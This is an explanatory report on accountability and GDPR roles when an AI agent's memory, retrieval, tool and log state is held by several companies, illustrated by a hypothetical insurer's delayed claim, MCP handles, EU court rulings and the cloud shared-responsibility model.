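# Accountability when an AI agent's state is spread across many organizations

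## Where an agent's state is kept and who runs each part

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps. At each step, the model's output determines the next action, such as searching a document collection, calling another company's program, or replying to the person who asked. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training fixes in advance. Nearly all information about a particular customer or task reaches the model later, from outside, usually as text. *Agent state* means all the stored or supplied information, outside the weights, that shapes what the agent does next.

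Several companies often hold parts of an agent's state. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), an organization can run every component itself, buy the whole agent as a service, or combine the two, for example by running the application on its own premises and keeping part of the memory in a cloud. When the state is split between companies, a wrong entry in one company's database can change how another company's agent treats a member of the public. It then takes some work to find out who can view the entry, who can correct or delete it, and who owes that person an explanation.

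### An insurer and its five suppliers

In a hypothetical example, a home insurer uses an agent to take in claims for burst pipes and storm damage. The insurer is the *deployer*, the organization that puts an agent to work for its own purposes. The agent runs on an agent platform's software. The platform sends text to a model company, which runs the language model and sends text back. A memory vendor hosts the *memory store*, a database of facts and summaries that the agent keeps from one session to the next. A retrieval vendor hosts the *retrieval store*, a searchable collection of documents, here the insurer's policy wordings and claims manual. The sixth organization, a contractor-booking firm, runs a *tool server*, a service that the agent calls to get data or take an action, here to find a plumber and reserve a visit. The insurer signed contracts with the platform and the booking firm.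 The platform chose the other three suppliers and pays them.

Two years ago a customer reported a leak, learned that the repair would cost less than her policy's excess (the part of a loss that she pays herself), and withdrew the claim. When the conversation ended, the platform had the model write a short summary. The model produced one containing the words "previous claim refused", and the memory vendor stored it. This spring, water came through her kitchen ceiling and she filed a new claim. The agent fetched the summary. The insurer's instructions send claims from customers with a refusal on file to manual review, so the agent put hers in a queue, where it stayed for eleven days, and did not book a plumber. The insurer's own claims system had correctly recorded a withdrawal, but no step in the agent's task involved checking that system.

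### How the agent builds its context

The *context* is the text that the model receives for one step. When the customer writes that water is coming through the ceiling, the platform's program assembles the context. It starts with standing instructions from the platform and the insurer, then adds any summaries that the memory store returns for her customer number. It also searches the retrieval store, which typically compares an embedding of her message (a list of numbers representing its meaning) with the embeddings of stored passages and returns the closest matches, here the manual's pages on water damage. It then adds descriptions of the available tools, followed by the conversation so far. The model company's service receives the whole text and returns either a reply or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool call, the platform makes the call, appends the result and sends the longer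 text back for another step.

AEPD points out that language models have no memory of their own, so developers have to add it as a separate component. The agency also finds the word "learning" misleading for what agents do with experience, because the model's weights need not change. The contents of the stores change instead. An agent's behavior can therefore shift overnight while its model stays the same. If "previous claim refused" were changed to "previous claim withdrawn", with every other word left the same, the agent would in all likelihood book the plumber. A new edition of the claims manual or a reworded tool description could have just as large an effect.

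AEPD concludes from this that an organization cannot anticipate the system's output without strict control over its information sources, the services it calls, their versions and the memory. The agency blames such cases on poor implementation rather than on agents themselves, though it concedes that control gets harder as the system grows. Strict control is difficult for the insurer because four of its suppliers can each alter part of the text, and the model company can replace the model.

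*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep state, describes a failure very close to the insurer's, in which a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in the search. Besides memories, the survey counts permissions, passwords, lists of open tasks and half-completed purchases as state. All of these carry over from one session to the next and can shape or authorize what the agent does.

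### Who runs each store

For an agent that a deployer buys in pieces, the usual division looks like this, though contracts and settings vary it a good deal.

| Kind of state | Who typically runs it | Who can read it | Who can change or erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context for one step | The platform assembles it and the model company processes it | Both companies; the deployer as far as the platform shows it | The platform, before sending; afterwards copies remain in histories and logs |
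| Memory store | A memory vendor or the platform | The vendor and the platform; the deployer through the platform | The vendor and the platform; the agent also writes to it as it works |
| Retrieval store | A retrieval vendor, with the deployer's documents | The vendor, the platform and the deployer | The deployer replaces a document; the vendor rebuilds the search index |
| Tool descriptions | The tool server's operator | Anyone who connects to the server | The operator; the platform can decline to pass them on |
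| Tool results | The operator produces them and the platform keeps them in the conversation | The operator, the platform and the model company | The operator in its own records, the platform in its history |
| Handles, and the records they refer to | The tool server's operator | Handle: anyone with the transcript. Record: the operator | The operator; the agent too, if the operator offers a tool for it |
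| Caches (temporary copies for speed) | Any of the companies | Whoever runs the cache, seldom anyone else | Whoever runs it; many entries also expire by themselves |
| Logs | Every company, separately | Each company its own | Each company its own, on its own schedule |

AEPD treats an agent's logs as a "shadow memory" alongside its working memory. Logs let an organization trace what its agent did, but they also collect personal data. If one model service supports several business processes, its logs collect the prompts and outputs of all of them, and the risk grows when an outside company runs the service. In the insurer's case, the model company's logs may hold several copies of the false summary, one from the day the model produced it and others from every step of the new claim. AEPD also describes calls to outside tools as partial outputs, which may leak personal data without the user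 or the deployer noticing.

The layout of the memory also matters. AEPD describes a range, from a single repository where the agent picks out what it needs to a memory that the operator partitions by business process, case and user. With a single repository, the customer's false refusal could also surface when she asks the same insurer about cover for her car.

### Sessions, handles and the booking server

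The booking firm's server uses the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The maintainers' release post of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in the directory for its Claude models alone.

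The Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture separates the *host*, the application that runs the agent (here the platform), from the servers it connects to. The full conversation stays with the host. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. According to the MCP documentation, the protocol covers only the exchange of context and leaves each application to manage that context as it likes. MCP therefore does not govern how the memory vendor keeps its summaries.

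Text from the server still ends up next to the insurer's own instructions. Every tool has a name and a schema, which lists the inputs it accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the design as "model-controlled", meaning that the model's output can trigger a call without a person pressing a button. The booking firm's wording can therefore steer the insurer's agent. A server may also label a tool as read-only or destructive. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers classify all these labels as hints, which the receiving software must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

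Until July 2026 an agent could open a *session* with a remote server. After an opening handshake, the server issued a session number, and every later request carried that number in a header that the model did not see. The server could keep state under that number, such as a half-filled shopping cart or an open browser window. According to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that abolished sessions, the problem was that nobody had settled how long a session lasts. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, so a cart was lost before the next call could use it. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it across every conversation until the user quit.

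The July revision removed both the handshake and the session, so every request now stands alone. A server that has to keep something between calls can issue a *handle*, as described in the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate. The server returns this identifier in an ordinary tool result, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. For example, the agent calls the booking server's `create_visit` tool with the customer's postcode. The server opens a record in its own database and returns the handle `vst_8c41f0`. The model then passes that handle to `add_photos` and later to `confirm_visit`, and each time the server looks up the record and works on it.

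Little changed for most servers. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source projects, in which 90 percent never referred to the session number and 2.5 percent stored application data under it. These figures are rough because a language model classified the projects. Servers for Stripe, GitHub and Notion already used their own identifiers.

The change does make the server's operator responsible for the state. "The server owns the state, the client holds a name for it," Alexander writes. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, tells developers that removing the session deletes no state and shifts responsibility for it to them. So the booking firm decides what it records about the customer's visit, how long it keeps the record and who may use the handle. Alexander recommends that operators state an expiry time in the tool's description, and suggests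 one tool for destroying a record and another for listing the open ones. He also wants servers to check the caller's identity on every call, because handles end up in chat logs and copied messages. On a server without a login, anyone who obtains the handle can use the record, so he recommends a long random identifier that expires.

All of this is non-binding guidance. MCP has no special type for handles, so the platform's software treats `vst_8c41f0` like any other string, even though it identifies a live record. If the platform condenses a long conversation and the handle is dropped, the agent can no longer refer to the record, which remains on the booking firm's machines as what Alexander calls orphaned state.

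Handles make a record's name visible but not its contents. The maintainers present them as a gain in visibility because the state is no longer hidden in the transport. An employee of the insurer who can open the platform's transcripts can now see that a record exists, which calls used it and what the server sent back, but not the booking firm's notes on the customer, its copies of her photographs or its way of ranking plumbers. The booking firm also has only a partial view, because it receives the calls but not the conversation that led to them.

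The revision also lets the platform running the client briefly hold some of the tool server's state. When a tool needs confirmation in mid-call, the server sends the client a question and a packet of working data, and the client returns the packet with the answer. In the maintainers' example, the packet decodes to a step number and the names of three files awaiting deletion.

### Accountability and the problem of many hands

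Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, auditor or superior. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, which can be informal and need not be imposed, but must be possible. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition also works for companies and is stricter than everyday usage. Publishing security certificates makes a memory vendor transparent but not accountable, because no particular forum examines the account. Answering the platform's questions out of goodwill does not make the vendor accountable either, because it has no duty to answer.

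Bovens also describes chains of accountability, in which civil servants answer to a minister and the minister answers to parliament. The minister is therefore a forum for the civil servants and an actor before parliament. In a similar chain, the customer can question the insurer, the insurer can question the platform, and the platform can question the memory vendor. If the memory vendor doesn't have to tell the platform where the summary came from, the insurer may be unable to tell the customer.

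If the customer still has a hole in her ceiling and somebody asks all six organizations what went wrong, each can give a true answer that describes only its own part. The model company answers that it produced a summary from the text it received, and the platform that its instruction for writing summaries had worked in thousands of other conversations. The memory vendor stored exactly what arrived, the retrieval vendor returned the right page of the manual, and the booking firm never heard from the agent. The insurer answers that nobody there wrote the false sentence.

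Thompson (1980) named this difficulty the *problem of many hands*. Writing about government, he observed that when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that blaming the person at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and willed. Bovens lists four strategies for a forum that faces the problem inside one organization: hold the organization itself to account, hold its head to account, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Holding the organization to account is convenient because the forum doesn't have to establish who inside it did what. The forum loses that convenience when there are six organizations. It can still treat the insurer as the head of the chain and leave it to pursue its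 suppliers, or it can judge each company by its contribution, which requires evidence of what each one did.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, recount how Helen Nissenbaum applied this problem to computing in 1996, observing that software is usually produced by groups and organizations, often with components from elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the picture has since changed again. Organizations now supply running services to one another, each keeps control of its own component, and typically no single actor controls the whole. A fault upstream passes into everything built on it, and a customer downstream may notice only some odd behavior and have little means of finding the source. They call the limit of what a company can see along the chain its *accountability horizon*. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly,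 perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, and often nothing beyond. The insurer knows its platform and may know the memory vendor by name, but the cloud company whose machines the memory vendor rents is probably beyond its horizon.

Cobbe and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how far along the chain real companies can see. Their paper also predates the spread of agents with long-term memory. Memory arguably makes matters worse, because a wrong summary remains after the conversation that produced it and can cause harm two years later. Cobbe and colleagues don't claim that everybody in a chain is equally responsible, or that singling out one organization is always wrong. Some suppliers, like the booking firm here, have no meaningful effect on the outcome. They also stress unequal power. Large providers tend to offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, so the company that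 faces the customer may have little say over the component that failed.

### Auditing, deleting and correcting

A forum that wants an explanation and a customer who wants her record fixed need different things from the companies that hold the state. *Auditing* an item means finding out what it contained, where it came from and which of the agent's steps used it. *Deleting* it means removing it and its copies. *Correcting* it means replacing it with an accurate statement and making sure the agent uses the new one.

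No company in the insurer's case has all three powers over the false summary. The memory vendor can delete the entry immediately but has no claims records to check it against. The insurer knows the truth but can reach the memory store only through the platform. The model company may have a log of the exact text the model received on the day, which would be the best evidence available, but editing the log would not affect the customer's next claim. Data protection law assigns duties by role. The *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and *processors* handle the data on its instructions. But a legal duty does not by itself give a company access to another company's database.

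These powers can also conflict. If the memory vendor deletes the summary on the day the customer complains, the agent stops using it, but the insurer loses a main piece of evidence about the delay. If the platform still has the old conversation, summarizing it again could reproduce the false sentence.

Ding and colleagues propose six questions for any item of state: what permits it to influence an action, whose tasks may use it, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether anyone can undo the decisions that followed from it, and whether it serves as evidence or as something closer to a command. Most of these questions have no good answer for the entry "previous claim refused". Nobody decided that a model's note should be enough to send a claim to review, and nothing in the entry identifies the conversation it came from. The 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, which they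 offer as a scoped map and not a census, focus more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or giving it up.

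## Deciding who is legally responsible for each store

A company's duties to the insurer's customer under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depend on its role. A controller has to tell her what it does with her data, answer her requests and be able to show that it complies with the law. A processor answers mostly to the controller and, for its own obligations, to regulators. A company with neither role has no duties to her under the GDPR, even if its database helped to delay her claim. If the insurer operates in the EU, it has to settle its own role and those of its five suppliers before anyone can say who has to deal with the false summary.

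### Controllers, processors and joint controllers

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The words "previous claim refused", filed under her customer number, are personal data when the insurer holds them, even though they are false. Processing means any operation on such data, including storage. The controller is whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing.

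Regulators interpret these definitions using *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, finalized in 2021. A controller has to decide the purposes and what the board calls the *essential means*: which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who may see them. It can leave practical matters, such as the choice of software or security details, to the processor. The memory vendor can therefore pick its own database software and remain a processor. If it decided by itself to keep every summary for ten years, it would be making a choice that belongs to the controller.

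Contracts help to identify the roles but do not settle them. A company that in fact decides why and how to use the data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. A weak bargaining position does not change the insurer's role either. In the EDPB's example, a cloud company offers a fully standardized storage service on take-it-or-leave-it terms. A business that keeps its customers' data there is still the controller, because it chose the service for its own purposes. Elvinger Hoss' *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, a law firm's note on the draft guidelines, adds that unequal power is no excuse for accepting terms that breach the GDPR. The provider must describe the service in detail and may not change its essential elements without the controller's approval.

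A controller doesn't need to see the data. In another of the board's examples, a company that commissions market research and tells the agency what to ask is the controller for the interviews, even though it receives only statistics. So the insurer can be the controller of a summary it can access only through the platform. The board also assesses each processing activity separately. One company can be a processor when it hosts the memory store and a controller when it mines the contents to improve its product. Going store by store is a convenient way to begin, but when a store has several uses, responsibility may have to be decided for each use.

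Article 26 covers joint controllers, who determine purposes and means together. They may make a common decision, or separate decisions that complement each other and are both necessary for the processing. A supplier that is merely paid for its work and has no purpose of its own for the data remains a processor. Joint controllers have to agree who does what and make the gist of the agreement available to the people concerned. The customer can exercise her rights against either of them, whatever they agreed. Their responsibility need not be equal, because it depends on the part each one played.

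### A sequence of questions for agents

AEPD applies these definitions to agents by asking what relationship the organization would have with each outside company if it did the same work without one. If a claims clerk used to phone the booking firm, the firm's role in that arrangement is the starting point. The organization then has to account for anything extra that the agent's components do with the data. The agency lists a series of typical cases, which fit into this order:

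1. Does the service receive personal data, or link the requests to a particular user? If it does neither, it has no role. AEPD's examples are services that supply opening hours or the value of financial assets, reached by an agent that passes on no identifiers. A service that gets no personal information but links requests to a user in order to do its job, for instance to save the context of a conversation, is a processor.
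2. Does it handle personal data as part of the deployer's own task? Then it is a processor. Storage, translation and reasoning by a language model can all fall here.
3. Is it an independent register or business with its own reasons for holding the data? Then data pass between two controllers. AEPD mentions public registers, a car rental firm that an agent asks for an employee's billing information, and a clinic whose agent sends treatment costs to a health insurer.
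4. Is the whole agent a bought service? Then its provider is a processor for the personal data it handles in the deployer's task, and the deployer also has to examine the chain of sub-processors behind it.

The controller should document the data flows and record the third parties involved in each system and their roles. Where the effect on people could be serious, AEPD asks for evidence beyond the formal paperwork, such as tests and a study of incidents that other controllers have reported. If the agent adds recipients the customer does not know about, the insurer must also tell her who they are.

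AEPD's list has no option for joint control. It also classes a service that receives personal data within the deployer's task as a processor, regardless of who chose the retention period or the recipients. An organization that follows the list should therefore check every "processor" answer against what the EDPB calls the "essential means" of processing.

### The six organizations

The insurer is the controller for handling the claim. It decided to use an agent, and the summary had an effect because of the insurer's instruction to send customers with a refusal on file to manual review. The insurer is also the controller for the data that its claims staff leave in the platform's logs when they use the system.

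Since the platform sells the insurer a running agent, it is a processor for the customer's conversation and the context it assembles. It is a controller for the data it needs to run its own business. The EDPB makes the same distinction for an email provider, which is normally the controller of its traffic and billing data but not of the personal data inside the messages.

The model company and the memory vendor work for the platform, which works for the insurer, so both are sub-processors. The memory vendor rents machines from a cloud company, which is also a sub-processor, one step further down the chain.

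The retrieval vendor is harder to classify. The claims manual and policy wordings contain no personal data, so if the platform sent only the search terms "ceiling, water damage", unlinked to any customer, the vendor would have no role under data protection law. But platforms often search with the customer's whole message or an embedding of it, and her message may give her address or mention the upstairs neighbor whose bath overflowed. The vendor becomes a sub-processor once it receives such queries or files them under her customer number. The platform's engineers may therefore determine the vendor's legal role without realizing it when they decide what a query includes.

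The insurer hired the booking firm directly, which suggests that the firm is a processor. But the firm's control over its visit records and its ranking of plumbers suggests that it is a controller. The EDPB gives the example of a payroll company, which is a processor because it follows an employer's instructions about whom to pay, how long to store the data and what to disclose. The bank that makes the payments is a controller because it decides for itself what data it needs. The booking firm looks more like the bank. It would look more like the payroll company if the insurer's contract fixed the contents of the record, the deletion date and the recipients, and ruled out any other use.

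| Organization | What it handles in the claim | Role | What would change the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Decides why the agent uses her data and what a past refusal leads to | Controller | No contract term could, while it makes these decisions |
| Platform | The context, the conversation history and its logs | Processor; controller for its own account and billing data | Using conversations to develop its own products |
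| Model company | The text of every step, and its logs | Sub-processor | Training its models on the text |
| Memory vendor | Summaries filed under a customer number | Sub-processor | Setting the retention period itself, or analyzing summaries for its own ends |
| Retrieval vendor | The manual, the policy wordings and search queries | None for the documents; sub-processor for queries with personal data | The platform stripping personal details from queries, which would leave it with no role |
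| Booking firm | Her postcode, her photographs and the visit record | Separate controller | The insurer dictating contents, retention and recipients, which would make it a processor |

### Vendors that use the data for themselves

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Suppose the memory vendor trains a ranking model on the summaries of all its clients' customers, without instructions to do so. It then needs its own legal basis for the training, has to inform the customers, who have probably never heard of it, and risks a penalty for going beyond its instructions. It remains a processor for the ordinary hosting of the same summaries.

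The vendor may instead have permission, for example if its terms allow it to use data "to improve our services" and the platform accepted them on the insurer's behalf. AEPD names retraining of language models and security as typical purposes unrelated to the original controller, and accepts that such uses can be lawful. If the vendor has permission, the insurer is disclosing claims data to another controller and must still ask whether that is compatible with the reason it collected the data. Security is a borderline case, since a processor must protect the data it holds for its client anyway. Logs that protect the insurer's data serve the insurer's processing, but it is harder to justify keeping prompts for years on that basis when the purpose is to study abuse across the model company's whole business.

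The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) reports that several global technology companies had plans of this kind. They intended to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages, but committed not to after talks with the regulator. The Commission, which leads the supervision of these companies in the EU, considers such training a breach of the GDPR. One of its concerns is for people who write to somebody with a connected agent without knowing that the agent can read what they send. The overflowing neighbor is in much the same position. The regulator did not issue a formal decision, so the episode is better evidence of what vendors wanted to do than of how a court would rule.

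A role can also change because of something the agent does. AEPD warns that an agent, by mistake or because of an attack, could give consent or enter into a contract on somebody's behalf to get access to a service. If the insurer's agent accepted a new tool server's terms to find an emergency plumber, and those terms allowed marketing, the customer's data would go to a new controller that no employee of the insurer had chosen.

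### Passing permission and duties down to sub-processors

Under Article 28(2), the platform needs the insurer's written authorization before it brings in another processor. The authorization can be specific, approving a named company, or general, approving the use of sub-processors in advance. Under a general authorization, the platform must announce any addition or replacement so that the insurer can object.

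If the platform wants to move the summaries to a cheaper memory vendor under a general authorization, it has to tell the insurer first. The insurer then needs someone to read the notice and understand that the new vendor will hold two years of claims history. The article gives the insurer a right to object but doesn't specify what happens if it does, so the contract has to settle whether the platform must keep the old vendor or the insurer may leave. AEPD suggests that agents could help here by automatically checking the changing terms of many suppliers.

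Data protection duties pass down the same chain by contract. Under Article 28(4), the platform's contract with the memory vendor must impose the same data protection obligations that the platform owes the insurer. These include following documented instructions, helping with customers' requests, deleting or returning the data when the service ends, and allowing audits. The vendor must do the same with the cloud company it rents from. If the memory vendor fails to meet its obligations, the platform remains fully liable to the insurer.

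This rule deals with part of the problem of many hands. The insurer doesn't have to prove which supplier failed before turning to the platform, because the platform is responsible for every supplier it engaged. But the rule only covers failures to meet data protection obligations. The memory vendor may have met all of its obligations by storing exactly what it received, and the platform may have followed every instruction. In that case the insurer can't pass responsibility to anyone else, since its own instruction allowed an unverified note to cause an eleven-day wait. The chain of responsibility also doesn't extend to the booking firm, which is a separate controller and answers to the customer and the regulator in its own right. The insurer has only the control over the firm that their contract provides.

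### The court's rulings on joint control

Three rulings of the EU's Court of Justice are a test of the table, because in each the court found that an organization shared responsibility for data it had little or no access to.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), an education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the visitors to improve its advertising, and the company received visitor statistics. The court held that the company was a joint controller, even though it used somebody else's ready-made system, because it had set parameters, such as its target audience, that shaped the processing. The insurer could have a similar arrangement with the platform. The platform would analyze claims conversations from all its clients to develop a fraud score that it sells. The insurer would select which kinds of claims to include and get a dashboard comparing it with its competitors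 in return. Calling the platform a processor for that analysis would be difficult to defend.

The EDPB considers that choosing another company's tool for one's own purposes will probably amount to a joint decision on the means. This does not make almost every deployer a joint controller with almost every vendor, because joint control also requires a shared or closely linked purpose, and a vendor that only performs a paid service has no purpose of its own to contribute. Still, the category of processor is narrower than many contracts imply. A National Law Review article on the 2020 draft described a trend toward treating recipients as joint controllers rather than processors.

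*Fashion ID* (2019) concerned an online clothing retailer that put Facebook's Like button on its site, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The retailer was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, which served both companies' economic interests, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The insurer's connection to the booking server is similar, and the two companies are arguably joint controllers for sending her postcode and photographs. Treating them as separate controllers fits better, because the insurer sends the data for its own purpose of getting her ceiling repaired, as the employer's payroll company does when it sends salary data to a bank. The answer could change if the firm also used the server's tool description to request her household income for marketing, and the insurer let the agent supply it in return for cheaper bookings. Even then, the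 insurer would not share responsibility for how the firm ranks its plumbers.

The third ruling, *IAB Europe* (2024), concerned an advertising trade association that wrote rules for recording website visitors' consent choices in a coded string. The association had no direct access to the data its members handled, but members had to follow the rules or risk suspension. The court held that the association could still be a joint controller for recording the choices if it influenced that processing for its own purposes, though it was not automatically responsible for what others later did with the data. The maintainers of MCP look safe by comparison, because their advice on handles is non-binding and they have no say in whose data pass through a server. A platform that admitted tool servers to its directory only if they recorded certain details about each customer would be closer to the association's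 position.

### Whether a customer number is personal data for the vendor

The memory vendor might object that it is not even a processor. It files summaries under customer numbers and has no list of names, so it may be unable to tell whom an entry is about. Such data are *pseudonymized*, meaning that someone has replaced the direct identifiers with codes and keeps the key elsewhere.

The court dealt with a comparable claim in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive data. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept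 of personal data* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarizes the judgment of 4 September 2025, which held that pseudonymized data are not personal data in all cases and for every person. If a recipient cannot identify the people the data relate to, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The duty to inform, however, belongs to the relationship between the controller and the person, so whether it applies depends on the controller's viewpoint when the data are collected.

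The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR uses the same definitions of personal data and pseudonymization. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, reads the judgment as explicitly confirming a "relative" approach, in which the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

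The insurer knows who its customer is, so it has to tell her about recipients such as the memory vendor, even if the vendor can't identify her from the summaries. The vendor's position is less certain. Its argument has some force if every entry is as bare as "previous claim refused". But a model writes these summaries in free text, and a single entry with a name or street address would undo the pseudonymization. The argument also conflicts with the AEPD's guidance, published five months after the judgment, under which a service that links requests to a user in order to save context is a processor even if the requests contain no personal information. The judgment's discussion of the duty to inform does not resolve that conflict. The insurer is better off insisting on a processor contract, because without one it has no enforceable instructions over the store, and a contract that proves unnecessary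 does little harm.

A change in EU law nearly strengthened the vendor's position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, one amendment would have established that data are not necessarily personal even if somebody could use them to identify an individual. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they wanted the definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

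On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position, which keeps the existing definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position adds wording on pseudonymization and on when a person is identifiable. A Council of the EU working paper places such wording in a new Article 29a, which would state in the body of the law that identifiability depends on the means somebody is reasonably likely to use, and would ask the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymization. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has its own position. Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026) reported in July that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition. Because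 both sides lean towards keeping it, vendors will probably have to keep arguing case by case from the court's judgment.

### Whether agents need new rules on roles

The AEPD treats an agent as one more means of processing and expects the existing concepts to be enough to determine who is responsible. By contrast, the January 2026 report *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists the problem of determining controller and processor responsibilities through the supply chain among the *novel* risks of agents.

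The ICO and AEPD disagree less than they appear to. The ICO doesn't propose new roles, and insists that organizations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. AEPD concedes that agents can bring in more parties and that the analysis gets harder as automation increases. Other European bodies also keep the existing roles of controller and processor. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports on draft guidelines under Convention 108, a data protection treaty separate from EU law. The draft, which was due for adoption in November 2026, states that describing a system as an agent should not "displace nor dilute or alter" these roles. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), out for consultation since July, still determine roles case by case when companies collect training data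 together.

The Spanish approach works well for the insurer because it has five known suppliers and can examine each one before the agent goes live. It works less well if the agent can choose among hundreds of tool servers while it runs. The definitions could still be used to identify who is responsible for each server, but perhaps only after the agent had sent the customer's data there. The AEPD's remedy is to configure the agent in advance so that it can reach only services whose terms someone has reviewed. This fits the ICO's finding that an agent's design affects how data protection law applies to it. It also gives up some of the flexibility that companies buy agents for.

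### State that is not personal data

The GDPR assigns these roles only for personal data, and much of an agent's state contains none. Suppose the retrieval vendor rebuilds its index and an outdated page of the claims manual resurfaces, telling the agent to send every claim from a top-floor flat to manual review. The customer lives on the top floor and waits eleven days again. The manual doesn't mention her, so hosting it gives the vendor no role, and Article 28 doesn't require a contract, notice before a change of supplier or an audit right for that part of the service. The insurer still processes her data when it applies the page to her claim, so she can question the insurer about it. But the GDPR gives the insurer no matching right against the vendor, whose index caused the delay. The same gap exists for standing instructions, tool descriptions and changes of model.

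The gap is narrower than it first appears. According to the Convention 108 draft that Rijo describes, intermediate operations and connected components may process personal data even if the initial input and the final output contain none. The retrieval vendor's query log is a likely place to find such data. However, the GDPR protects people, not companies. If the policyholder were a bakery trading as a limited company, a false note about its past claims would generally fall outside the GDPR, apart from anything it revealed about the owner or the staff. The bakery would have to rely on its contract with the insurer, and the insurer on its contracts with the suppliers.

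## Dividing duties between vendors and the deployer

Before the insurer can rely on its contracts with suppliers, it has to decide which company does what. Cloud providers faced the same problem when businesses began running their systems on rented machines. They responded with the *shared responsibility model*, a published division of security duties between a service provider and its customer. In 2026 two industry groups adapted the model for agents.

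### How the dividing line moves

In cloud computing, the provider protects the service it runs and the customer protects what it puts there. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, Amazon Web Services (AWS) is responsible for the hardware, software, networking and facilities behind its cloud, and Microsoft Azure is responsible for its physical hosts, networks and data centers. Who is responsible for the rest depends on which services the customer buys.

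A customer of *infrastructure as a service* rents machines and storage, and must install and patch the operating system and everything that runs on it. With *platform as a service*, the provider also maintains the operating system, and the customer is responsible for its own code and settings. With *software as a service*, the provider runs the finished application, but the customer still decides who may log in, what they may do and what data to put in it. For unclear cases, eSecurity Planet's *Cloud Security* suggests as a rule of thumb that whoever built a service generally secures it, and that a customer who can change a security setting is responsible for it.

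The insurer's chain contains several of these arrangements. The memory vendor rents machines from a cloud company and has to patch them itself. The platform uses the vendor's database as a ready-made service, so it leaves the patching to the vendor but decides which of its own programs may read the summaries. The insurer buys something close to a finished application and chooses which employees may open the transcripts. This model of dividing duties covers one provider and one customer at a time, but the platform and the memory vendor each act as both. SiliconANGLE similarly contrasts cloud computing, which divided responsibility by layer of infrastructure, with agents, which distribute authority across a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers.

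Misunderstandings about who is responsible for what are common even between two companies. The US National Security Agency warned in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) that customers often wrongly assume the provider handles safeguards that are the customer's job.

### Capital One and Snowflake

In March 2019 an intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One, a bank that kept its records on AWS. Most of the data came from credit card applications, and it included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers. The intruder, a former AWS engineer, found a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. She got it to relay a request to an internal AWS service that issues temporary credentials to machines. The bank had also given the firewall permission to list and read files in its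 storage, which a firewall doesn't need to do, so the credentials opened the files.

Under the shared responsibility model, both mistakes were the customer's. In August 2020 the US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud and for fixing the weaknesses too slowly. It did not fine Amazon. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a customer lawsuit that had also named Amazon. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren thought Amazon shared the blame, because its competitors had already protected their credential services against this kind of relayed request. In November 2019 AWS released a version of its service that requires an extra token first, but customers had to switch it on.

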